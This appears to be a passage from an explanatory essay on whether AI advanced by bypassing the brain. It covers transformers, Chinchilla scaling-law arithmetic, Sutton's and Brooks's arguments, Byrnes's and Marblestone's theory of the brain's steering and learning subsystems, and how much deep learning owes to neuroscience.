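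AI researchers remained interested in the brain after AlexNet. Marblestone places the high point of brain-inspired optimism a year later, when DeepMind, drawing partly on neuroscience, built a system that learned to play Atari video games. In the mid-2010s, according to The Transmitter, the way forward for language also seemed to be recurrent networks, whose connections loop back on themselves, as some of the brain's do.

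A recurrent network reads a text in order and updates an internal state at each word. Because each state depends on the one before, a computer can't process the 500th word until it has finished the 499th, however many processors it has. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the loops. Their transformer computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value, and combines them by the formula

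attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) × V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all the tokens, and d is the length of each key. Multiplying a token's query by another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the network uses the weights to average the values. In "the bank of the river", the network can use information from "river" directly when it interprets "bank". During training, a computer can do this for every position in the text at once.

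The larger of the two main transformers scored 28.4 on a standard measure of English-to-German translation after 3.5 days of training on eight processors. The best earlier system in Vaswani and colleagues' comparison scored 26.4 and used more than three times as much computing. This is the strongest example in favour of extending Sutton's lesson to the brain, because giving up a brain-like feature allowed the researchers to use far more processors at once.

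### What the scaling laws predict

Once developers could train much larger models, they needed to know whether the extra cost would be worthwhile. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by measuring how the loss, a measure of prediction error, fell as models grew. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary, and were trained on up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages. When neither data nor training time was the limit, each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Similar rules held for computing, over about a hundred-million-fold range, and for data, over a range of at least a few hundredfold.

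The network's proportions mattered much less than its size. A transformer with six wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Developers could therefore improve their models without first finding the ideal arrangement of layers or working out the brain's. But Kaplan and colleagues mostly compared transformers with other transformers, so their results leave open whether a very different design would matter.

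They advised developers to spend most of any extra computing on larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this had left the largest models short of data. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. One reason for the disagreement was that Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the training steps) for every length of run, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed to be. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

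L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because human writing is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss that a limited number of parameters adds, and the third is the loss that limited training data adds.

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, and that rounding had made the published constants even less accurate. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

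With these values, the formula can be used to compare Gopher, an existing model, with Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their advice. Training the two took about the same amount of computing, which is roughly 6 × N × D for each model.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
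| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little data, so Chinchilla, a model a quarter of its size, could beat it. The formula predicts that the probability a model typically gives to the right token rises only from 13.5% for Gopher to 13.9% for Chinchilla, when the most any model could reach is 16.2%. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test with exam questions from many subjects. That is more than seven percentage points above Gopher, a gain the formula could not predict because it predicts only the loss.

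The original constants also favour Chinchilla over Gopher, but they imply that the best model would use about 70 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla used 20, which matches the corrected constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives a best ratio of tokens to parameters that is proportional to C^((α − β)/(α + β)), where C is the training compute. Because the exponents α and β are nearly equal, a thousand times more compute lowers the ratio by only about 16%. For runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, however, Besiroglu and colleagues could narrow the best ratio only to between 4 and 40. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers deliberately train some small models on far more data than this ratio calls for, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

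Each further improvement takes more computing than the last. With the corrected constants, halving the error due to limited model size takes about 7.3 times as many parameters, and halving the error due to limited data takes about 6.7 times as many tokens. Doing both takes about 49 times as much computing.

These formulas describe a pattern that researchers only partly understand. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is unclear why this kind of loss follows a power law, though Ganguli credits recent work with explaining the part that concerns data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computing between small and large runs grew. The predictions were still useful enough to change how companies spent money, and Ganguli writes that scaling laws captured the industry's imagination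 and led to large investments in energy, computing and data. Brain researchers had no comparable curve for estimating how much progress toward a working mind another €100 million would bring.

### Chips, experiments and customers

Sutton's explanation relies on cheap computing, but brain simulators could buy computers too, and Blue Brain had supercomputers. AlexNet ran on two Nvidia graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep CNNs*, an online summary of the paper. Manufacturers had developed such cards for video games, which, like neural networks, need the same simple arithmetic done on many numbers at once, so AI developers did not have to pay for the chips' early development. Extra processors helped Blue Brain much less, because it lacked measurements of the connections between real neurons.

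Researchers who trained networks also got feedback much faster. Vaswani and colleagues trained their smaller transformer in 12 hours. At that rate, researchers could test about 700 variations a year on one machine with eight processors, and use the loss to tell which were better. A team building a brain model might need years to collect the data for one attempt and then, as happened with Blue Brain, have no agreed test of whether it worked.

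The largest AI models are an exception, because developers can usually afford to train each one only once. Scaling laws let developers use cheaper runs to plan these models, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with hundreds of runs before building Chinchilla.

Customers and investors could then pay for the next step, because a translation program is useful even when it makes mistakes and becomes more useful as it improves. A brain emulation with half its connections missing may be worth very little, and the Human Brain Project depended on public money from start to finish. Funding explains why learning from data later got so far ahead, but not how it first took the lead, since neither AlexNet, trained on two graphics cards in 2012, nor the Transformer, trained on eight processors in 2017, required a large budget.

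Fast feedback probably mattered most at the beginning. It was the one advantage that brain researchers could not have bought at the time.

### Human knowledge in the data

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that people still contributed knowledge to AI systems, but in places where Sutton didn't count it. People designed convolution, chose a suitable network for each problem, and labelled the training images. His example was a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red in almost any light. In Brooks's view, collecting enough labelled pictures to teach a network this is just as much "building knowledge in" as programming the knowledge directly.

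Brooks was right that human ingenuity remained essential. Vaswani and colleagues credit members of their team with designing and testing countless variants of the transformer. Sutton could reply that this effort went into a general method, which later developers used for many tasks without redesigning it for each. A commenter on Brooks's post suggested the sensible compromise of building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution does this reasonably well, unlike a hand-written list of facial features.

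Language models don't need labels, since the next token in a text is already the right answer. But they depend even more on human knowledge, because people wrote the text. Kaplan and colleagues chose language partly because the world's text offered so much data. They also relied on readers' judgement to select it, using only web pages that someone had linked to on the discussion site Reddit and that other users had rated well enough.

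Developers did not need to know how brains work because they had an enormous record of what brains produce. Their reliance on that record may be the most important qualification to the story of AI bypassing the brain. A written proof or a set of instructions contains the result of someone's thinking, and a network can learn to produce similar results by other means. The record is not enough by itself, since it existed long before good language models did. Some tasks don't require it. Programs have learned to play Go by playing against themselves, because the rules determine who has won. But no such rule scores performance across the full range of intellectual work, and human text covers a large part of that range.

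Brooks also objected to the cost. He expected training to become too expensive for anyone but very large companies, just as improvements in chips were slowing down, and he doubted that this was sustainable. He was right about who could afford it, but the expense has not stopped training runs from growing so far. The most expensive translation system in Vaswani and colleagues' 2017 comparison took about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP to train. By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4 took more than 400,000 times as much in 2025. If the price of computing had halved every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, it would have fallen only about ninefold between the two. Developers therefore got most of the increase by spending more, rather than from the falling prices that Sutton emphasised.

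### Sutton's doubts about language models

Many developers cited *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to build larger language models, but Sutton himself doubted that they were a good example of its lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that language models use massive computing but called them "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected them to run out of human data and be surpassed by systems that learn from experience, by acting in the world and seeing what happens. If so, language models would become another case of a method that relies on human knowledge being overtaken by a more general one.

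Sutton's main complaint was that a language model has no goal in the world that would make one answer better than another. He said it learns what a person would say in a situation, and doesn't change when something unexpected happens to it in use. Patel replied that developers could start with a language model and then train it further on experience. Some already did this with mathematics, where a model can try many solutions and get a reward for correct ones, and such models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics was a special case, because a machine can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions without observing the world. He accepted that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge, but thought that in practice they always became too attached to it.

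The history of Go supports both of them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned without human games and became stronger than its predecessor AlphaGo, as Sutton would expect. But AlphaGo, which used human knowledge, was already better than any human player. A method can therefore reach human level before a more general method replaces it. Even if Sutton is right about the long run, language models could be the first route to human-level AI.

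Sutton thinks researchers should study how animals learn, but he did not suggest copying the brain. He told Patel that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He also described his lesson as an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70.

### Whether more scaling is enough

By 2026, scaled-up networks were very uneven in their abilities. The models that won gold at the Olympiad solved problems that few people can, yet Marblestone writes that no current AI system can fully continue learning after training. Ganguli says AI has a broader range of abilities than any human but also makes egregious mistakes that no human would.

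We cannot tell from the scaling laws whether more of the same training will close these gaps. The laws predict a model's loss on text, and nobody knows what loss would correspond to human-level ability, or whether any loss would be low enough. A model can approach the unavoidable loss E, but E is the limit for predicting what people write, which is a different task from running a laboratory or a company.

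Data may also run short. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP. A single run at this ratio using Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP would train a model with about 2 trillion parameters on about 41 trillion tokens. A run with a hundred times as much compute would need about 410 trillion tokens. Ganguli puts the training text of a modern language model at around ten trillion words. Developers could reuse text, generate more of it with other models, or let models learn from the results of their own actions, but the formula gives little indication of how well any of these would work.

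Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators and a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the period of simple scaling is over. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expected another age of research from 2026. Others are more confident in the present approach. Marblestone reports that many AI researchers think a sufficiently large and sophisticated language model might store enough knowledge to manage without continual learning. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, however, thinks that language models will not scale to general intelligence and that AI researchers will eventually arrive at the same broad design as the human brain.

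## The case that brain-like designs will still be needed

If Byrnes is right, scaling has only postponed the need for brain-like designs. Trained networks have gone much further without the brain's design than Hawkins thought possible, but the brain is still the only system we know of that covers the full range of human intellectual work. That doesn't show that AI needs the brain's design, since aircraft fly without feathers. Byrnes and Marblestone argue more specifically that the brain contains an elaborate innate system that directs its own learning, and that AI developers have hardly explored anything like it.

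### The sweet lesson

Marblestone worked on neuroscience at DeepMind and now runs the research organisation Convergent Research. In his essay for Asterisk, he divides modern AI into three ingredients: architectures, learning rules such as gradient descent, and training signals such as a loss or a reward. He thinks developers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but neglected training signals, where he expects neuroscience to help. He calls this the "sweet lesson", in contrast to Sutton's "bitter lesson".

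A language model's first and longest stage of training uses one simple signal, the loss on the next token. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone told Patel that evolution may have given the brain many signals, each training particular areas at particular stages of development. An animal can't learn much from survival and reproduction alone, because by the time it got the signal it would be dead or would have failed to mate. It needs earlier rewards, such as food and warmth. Young animals also enjoy play, which builds skills they will use only later.

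This idea also bears on Kurzweil's argument about the genome. Patel suggested that a reward rule might take only a line of code, so a small genome could hold a thousand such rules without encoding anything an adult knows. Hawkins looked for the key to intelligence in an algorithm that the whole cortex shares, but Marblestone thinks much of the missing design may lie outside the cortex, in the regions that train it.

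### Two subsystems

Marblestone took much of this picture from Byrnes, a former physicist. Byrnes, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, divides the brain by whether each part "learns from scratch", meaning its outputs are useless at first and improve only with experience.

Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of the human brain learns from scratch. This learning subsystem includes the cortex, the hippocampus (which helps to form memories), the striatum (which helps to select actions) and the cerebellum. Its learning rules and general layout are innate, but its adjustable connections start out random. He says a few neuroscientists agree with this hypothesis, a few disagree, and most have never considered it.

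The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem at the base of the brain, is the steering subsystem. Byrnes compares its circuits to "business logic", the rules in a company's software, such as which form to attach to a Californian tax return. The brain has rules for getting goosebumps when cold and for vomiting. Another rule is to reward the cortex for getting food when the body is short of it. Differences in these rewards could explain why similar learning machinery makes squirrels good at burying nuts and humans good at gaining social status.

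The steering subsystem needs its own sensory processing. A dark shape expanding overhead often means a diving bird, and a mouse has to run the first time it sees that shape. Its genes can't connect the running response to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and nothing determines in advance which of its neurons will represent the shape. The superior colliculus, a separate visual centre in the brainstem, detects such simple cues without learning them.

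Simple cues alone cannot explain most human motives. A scientist may feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a colleague she admires, but no innate circuit could recognise a "colleague". Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors connect learned concepts such as "colleague" to innate reactions.

### From tickling to jokes

Laughter is one of his best-developed examples. In *A Theory of Laughter*, Byrnes adopts the popular view that laughter signals play, which helps to prevent a practice fight from turning into a real one. He proposes an innate rule: laugh when there is some evidence of danger and stronger evidence of safety. A Thought Assessor could extend this rule from tickling to jokes as follows:

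1. A father tickles his baby. The sudden touch on a vulnerable part of the body is evidence of danger, and the father's familiar presence is stronger evidence of safety, so the innate circuit makes the baby laugh.
2. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and predicts whether the laughter circuit is about to fire.
3. Inputs that improve the prediction keep their connections to the assessor, while the others weaken.
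4. As the child grows, her cortex forms concepts such as embarrassment and rule-breaking, and the neurons that represent them become useful inputs. A story about a teacher's blunder can then make her laugh, although her steering subsystem has no concept of a teacher.

A standard learning rule from AI shows how the third step might work, though the brain's rule may differ. Suppose an assessor has two inputs, one active when the father's hands approach and the other when the room is light. It predicts laughter by adding the weights of the active inputs, and after each event it adjusts those weights:

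change in weight = 0.5 × (what happened − prediction)

Laughter counts as 1 and its absence as 0. Both weights start at 0, so a tickle in a light room raises both to 0.5. Next the room is light but nobody tickles the baby. The assessor predicts 0.5, the baby does not laugh, and the weight for light falls to 0.25. After each event happens once more, the weight for hands is 0.625 and the weight for light is about 0.19. With repetition they approach 1 and 0, so the assessor's predictions come to depend almost entirely on the hands.

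Byrnes thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of assessors. One would predict how rewarding a thought is overall, and others would predict reactions such as crying or fleeing.

The theory of laughter is currently hard to test. Byrnes admits that he would answer many counterexamples by saying that his rule was oversimplified, and that readers could fairly call this special pleading. He expects that a laboratory could find the responsible neurons with standard methods, but he could not identify them and thought nobody had studied them yet. Marblestone, however, writes that researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats. *"Laughing" rats and the evolutionary antecedents of human joy?* (2003) describes the ultrasonic chirps that rats make during play and tickling, which may be related to human laughter. The chirps support the idea that laughter began as a play signal, but they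 do not show that an assessor links laughter to learned concepts.

### Evidence from mice, flies and songbirds

Marblestone calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details", but he cites several findings that fit its outline. In a 2023 study, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone expects innate circuits to require many cell types, because a neuron that has to find a particular partner without learning probably needs its own chemical markers.

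Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, describe the pattern with a power law:

number of cell types ∝ (number of neurons)^b

In steering regions b is above 1, so the number of cell types grows faster than the number of neurons. Learning regions have a b below 1, and larger ones mostly contain more copies of the same types. This could explain how the human cortex grew to twice the size of a chimpanzee's in only about six million years, since the growth required more of the same cells rather than new types.

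The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it is not independent support for Byrnes. Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems, and they also thank Marblestone. Their data are good evidence that the steering regions contain a lot of specialised circuitry, but don't show how much of it trains the cortex. Swallowing, one of their own examples, coordinates dozens of muscles with breathing and would need specialised cells even if none of them ever sent a training signal.

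More direct evidence comes from fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, a centre for learning associations. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came closer to the bird's memory of an older tutor's song. When the bird sings to a mate instead of practising, the same circuits suppress these error signals. An animal's reward can therefore depend on a learned memory and on its social situation, as Byrnes's theory requires. These findings still fall well short of showing that brains have an assessor for friendship or shame.

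### Which critics of language models need neuroscience

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, also rejects language models as a route to human-level intelligence, but engineers can build and test his alternative without new discoveries about the brain. He argues that predicting text does not give a machine an adequate model of the physical world or a good way to plan. He wants AI to learn such a model by predicting events in an abstract form, then use it to compare possible actions before acting. His design includes fixed, built-in objectives that resemble Byrnes's steering subsystem, and Marblestone notes that the two proposals overlap.

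Hawkins still relies on neuroscience. His Thousand Brains Project, which began in 2024, develops open-source software based on his theory of the cortex. In this theory, each of the cortex's many small columns learns its own models of objects through movement, and the columns then settle on an answer by something like a vote. If he has misunderstood the cortex, the main reason to expect this design to work is gone.

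Byrnes's position depends less on brain research. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 1. What's the problem*, he defines brain-like AGI as AI that shares key ingredients of human intelligence, "presumably (though not necessarily)" because people reverse-engineered them. AI researchers might also find the same methods by trial and error. In that case, Byrnes could be right about the final design even though Kurzweil and Hawkins were wrong about how people would find it.

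### Whether large models can manage without these features

The main reply is that a large enough language model might not need the brain's features, including continual learning and a separate model of the world. Marblestone accepts that if so, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety. He also concedes that infants may need an innate interest in faces and eye contact to learn from other people, but language models learned language without either, which weakens his case. He told Patel that he doesn't strongly claim that language models can't reach general intelligence. He finds them "weirdly different" from brains, and thinks a transformative change may be about ten years away.

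Byrnes is more confident that language models will fall short, but their lack of the brain's innate rewards is not his main reason. He thinks general intelligence requires only a few of these, such as curiosity and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to people and language, and that an AI may need them only early in training. He associates intelligence more with the size of the learning subsystem. The part of the brain that largely corresponds to the cortex and striatum makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. He expects human-level AI to keep updating a model of the world throughout its life and to use that model to choose actions that bring reward. The sweet lesson is therefore a stronger argument about what an AI would want than about how to make it intelligent.

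In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes predicted that language models would "plateau" before they transformed the world. In a June 2026 update, he regretted the word. He pointed out that chess programs improve every year but nobody expects them to take over the world, and that language models might likewise keep getting better at some things while remaining bad at others that matter. He also thinks that, with better algorithms, GPT-4's scale or much less would be plenty. He withholds his reasons because he fears that publishing them could bring dangerous AI sooner, so outsiders cannot judge the central argument for his forecast.

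Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, expects developers to stay with language models for as long as larger ones keep improving. If progress stops, he thinks they will quickly try the alternatives that people have already proposed, using the computing they already have. He also argues that even a fundamentally new design might come soon. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer people have already waited for something, the longer they should expect to keep waiting. One version of the rule is

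chance of still waiting after t more years = T ÷ (T + t)

where T is the number of years since the last such advance. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so an advance of similar importance has a 25% chance of arriving within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the 25% point is about five years away. These figures are weak evidence, because each relies on a single past interval and on his choice of landmarks. But Byrnes also thinks that 10 or 20 years is enough time to invent and scale up a new method, so rejecting language models does not commit anyone to a long wait.

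The dispute could be hard to settle if developers gradually added continual learning and planning to language models and the result reached human level, because both sides could claim to have been partly right. The clearest evidence against Byrnes's view would be a model of today's general design that could do the full range of human intellectual work. His case would be much stronger if language models kept improving on tests but failed at the same important tasks for years, and a system with a different design then overtook them.

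### Why human social instincts matter for alignment

Byrnes studies the brain mainly because he worries about what a brain-like AI would want. Its developers would have to give it some innate drives, which he sorts into three groups:

| Kind of drive | Examples | Whether a brain-like AI would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, perhaps attention to people and language | Yes |
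| Other human drives | Compassion, guilt, fairness, hunger, fear of spiders | Only if developers work out how it operates and choose to include it |
| Unlike anything in humans or animals | Increasing a company's bank balance | Yes, by default |

He places compassion in the second group because some highly capable sociopaths understand the world and other people well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. If intelligence does not require those instincts, a developer could build a very capable AI that did not care what happened to anyone.

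In most people, however, innate circuits lead a powerful learner to care about others, even though those circuits contain no concept of a friend. Byrnes wants to find out how, so that developers have a starting point for designing an AI's rewards. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has already identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the animals meet again. Marblestone proposes comparing the steering circuits of mammals with different social instincts, and estimates that significant progress would cost from hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars.

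He warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligent AI. Chen and Macosko point out that the brain's own steering can also fail, since innate drives for rich food and social approval serve people badly in a world of processed sugar and social media. An AI with similarly fixed drives could fail in the same way if its surroundings changed. Byrnes does not recommend copying human instincts wholesale, since they include spite and status-seeking as well as compassion, and they normally develop in a child with a human body and upbringing.

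## How much deep learning owes to neuroscience

Byrnes and Marblestone want AI developers to borrow more from the brain. If developers had already borrowed a great deal, deep learning would itself be a way of building AI from the brain, not a way of bypassing it. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), by Zador, Escola and colleagues including Hawkins, LeCun and Marblestone, comes close to this view, calling neuroscience "an essential driver of progress" in AI. The Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman reviewed the same history in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024) and concluded that AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain, and that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

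They disagree partly because deep learning could owe something to the brain in several ways. An engineer can take loose inspiration from it, such as the idea that many simple connected units might compute something useful. Copying a mechanism is more demanding, because the program has to work the way the biology works. Reverse-engineering in Kurzweil's sense goes further and requires working models of whole brain regions. Deep learning contains a lot of loose inspiration and a few partly copied mechanisms, but nobody arrived at it by reverse-engineering the brain.

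### From the neuron to the convolutional network

McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. With two inputs and a threshold of 2, it fires only when both inputs are on, which is the logical operation "and". Lowering the threshold to 1 turns it into "or". Rosenblatt's perceptron added learning, and today's networks still use similar units.

Deep learning did inherit ideas from neuroscience, but descent from a neuroscience paper does not make a machine brain-like. As The Transmitter points out, John von Neumann's 1945 outline of the modern digital computer cited only that same 1943 paper, yet nobody would call an office computer a product of reverse-engineering the brain. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* objects that AI never updated its model of the neuron, although a real neuron may be about a hundred times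 more complex. Later discoveries about neurons may still prove useful, but deep learning got this far without them.

Convolutional networks owe more to biology. Each of the cat cells that Hubel and Wiesel reported in 1959 responded to light in one small part of the visual field. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima arranged similar detectors in layers in his "neocognitron", and in 1989 LeCun and colleagues trained a network of this type with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), written mostly at DeepMind, also traces "pooling" to recordings from visual cortex. A pooling unit passes on the strongest signal from a group of neighbouring detectors, so the network can still recognise an object that has moved slightly.

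Gershman compared these networks with Hubel and Wiesel's original reports and found that the networks contradict the data. In a convolutional layer, all the detectors of one kind are identical copies, shifted to different places. The cat's cells responded to areas that varied in shape and in size, from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field. Thirty-six of the cells responded through only one eye and nine through either, a difference that the networks don't model.

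The assumption that all the detectors in a layer are identical was inaccurate for the brain but very useful to engineers, because it greatly reduced the number of weights. Suppose a layer covers a grid of 100 by 100 positions, and each detector looks at a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. If every detector had its own weights, the layer would need 10,000 × 25 = 250,000 weights. Identical detectors can share one set of 25. Engineers therefore kept the brain's local detectors and layers, but gained much of their advantage by discarding the variety that biologists had found.

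### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the other standard example of a debt. Many of its programs use temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from changes in its own predictions instead of waiting for the final reward. Leaving out a factor that makes later rewards count for less, the rule is

error = reward now + new prediction − previous prediction

Suppose an animal has learned that a bell means food, so its prediction on hearing the bell is 1. A light then starts to come on before the bell. The animal's prediction on seeing the light is 0 at first, so when the bell rings the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and its prediction for the light rises before any food has arrived. Animals do learn to value a signal merely because it precedes another signal, and Hassabis and colleagues credit research on this effect with helping to shape the method.

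Gershman accepts the connection but thinks it was weak. Sutton, who later wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, and his colleague Andrew Barto published a model of animal conditioning in 1981 and another in 1990. They had largely the same animal data both times, but only the second model used temporal-difference learning. Gershman argues that if the data had been enough to suggest the algorithm, they should have found it by 1981. Between the two models, they worked out the structure of the learning problem.

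The evidence from the brain came later still, when the algorithm already existed. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz and colleagues showed that the firing of dopamine neurons closely resembles the error in the formula. A monkey's dopamine neurons respond to an unexpected reward, but once a signal reliably predicts the reward, they respond to the signal instead. This is one of the best matches found between an algorithm and the brain.

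Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) are inconsistent on this point in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report that grew out of a National Science Foundation workshop. They acknowledge that Sutton and Barto formalised the signal independently of Schultz, but a few lines later they include it among advances that engineers each extracted from "a specific neuroscience finding". Hassabis and colleagues avoid this problem by defining neuroscience to include psychology. On that definition, AI does owe temporal-difference learning partly to neuroscience, but through studies of animal behaviour rather than knowledge of how brains work.

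DeepMind's Atari agent is a better example of deep learning borrowing a mechanism from the brain. According to a prominent theory, the hippocampus records an experience after a single exposure and replays it during sleep and rest, so that the cortex can absorb it gradually among other memories. The Atari agent also stored its experiences and trained on them again later. Otherwise it would have trained on long runs of nearly identical game screens, which makes learning unstable. Hassabis and colleagues write that the theory directly inspired the method, and they compare the agent's store to "a very primitive hippocampus".

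DeepMind's researchers are a good source on their own motives, but the idea did not come only from neuroscience. The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already described experience replay for learning programs in 1992. Hassabis and colleagues write that the theory of the hippocampus began as an answer to a problem with artificial networks, which tend to forget one task when they learn another. Researchers used this weakness to explain a feature of the brain, then used that explanation to build a better network.

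### Backpropagation and the transformer

The two components that matter most to current language models owe less to the brain. One is backpropagation. Hassabis and colleagues point out that a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists first saw its value for studying intelligence. But they did not find it by examining brains, and for decades many researchers thought brains could not use it.

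One difficulty is that backpropagation sends errors backwards through the same weights that carried signals forwards, whereas the brain's forward and backward connections do not match in this way. Another is that each weight has to change according to errors many layers away, while a synapse mostly has access to the activity of the two cells it joins. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues weakened the first objection by showing that a network could still learn when errors were sent back through fixed random connections, because its forward weights adjusted until the random signals became useful. Others have built networks that approximate backpropagation using only local information. These experiments make it more plausible that the brain does something similar, but they do not show that it does. In this work, neuroscientists were looking in the brain for an algorithm that engineers already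 had.

The word "attention" makes the transformer sound more biological than it is. *NeuroAI and Beyond* traces the mechanism to the principle that the cortex gives its limited resources to the most relevant inputs, while Zador and colleagues' 2022 paper claims only loose inspiration. According to The Transmitter, even the resemblance is slight. A transformer's attention scores the relationship between every pair of words, which is not what most cognitive neuroscientists mean by the term. It also multiplies one set of activities by another, which would be awkward for neurons because their connections multiply activity by a more or less stable strength. A transformer also has no internal sense of time, so a chatbot built on one cannot wait ten seconds before answering without using an outside program.

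The history of attention supports the same conclusion. The blog post *The promise of NeuroAI* recounts that neuroscientists built an attention-like mechanism into a model of vision in 1998, but that machine-learning researchers neglected it. In 2014, computer scientists working on translation were using networks that had to compress each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and long sentences came out badly. To address this, they let the network use all the original words, weighing each by its relevance to the word being produced. According to the post, they took nothing from the 1998 work. Hassabis and colleagues list the 2014 system among those that draw on the idea of attention in the brain, so its intellectual origin is disputed. But the problem it solved came from engineering, and the transformer then dropped recurrent connections, which had been the most brain-like part of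 such systems.

### Whether anyone can read a design off the brain

Gershman has a more general reason for doubting that brain research will lead AI. Scientists can't read the brain's principles directly from recordings of neurons, so they have to know what kind of structure to look for. Many of the ideas neuroscientists use for this came from other fields, including information theory, which came from Claude Shannon's work on communication. Gershman also thinks engineers who want to borrow from the brain can't decide which details matter without a theory of the computation.

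*The promise of NeuroAI* gives the Kalman filter as an example. Rudolf Kálmán, an electrical engineer, published this method of estimating a moving object's position from noisy measurements in 1960. NASA engineers developed it for navigating to the Moon. They chose it because it suited a small onboard computer, without considering the brain. In 1995 cognitive scientists found that it predicted how people keep track of their own hands in the dark, and in 2007 neuroscientists proposed a circuit that could carry it out.

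Hassabis and colleagues concede part of this argument. They write that neuroscience has "rarely involved a simple transfer of full-fledged solutions", and that it has mostly supplied questions and first leads. They also say that, unlike Blue Brain, they are more interested in what the brain computes and by what algorithm than in how its cells carry the algorithm out. Neither side believes that AI developers took a finished design from the brain. The two sides still dispute how much hints from neuroscience mattered, which is hard to settle because nobody can test how long engineers would have taken to invent convolution without Hubel and Wiesel.

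The same uncertainty affects the comparison with aircraft. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes the DeepMind researcher David Pfau pointing out that the Wright brothers "were obsessed with understanding how birds flew." When GPT-3 was current, the newsletter called it a fool's errand to build human-level machines by trial, error and scale, because AI still lacks an equivalent of aerodynamics. Human-level AI does not exist yet, but the progress since then makes that judgement look too confident.

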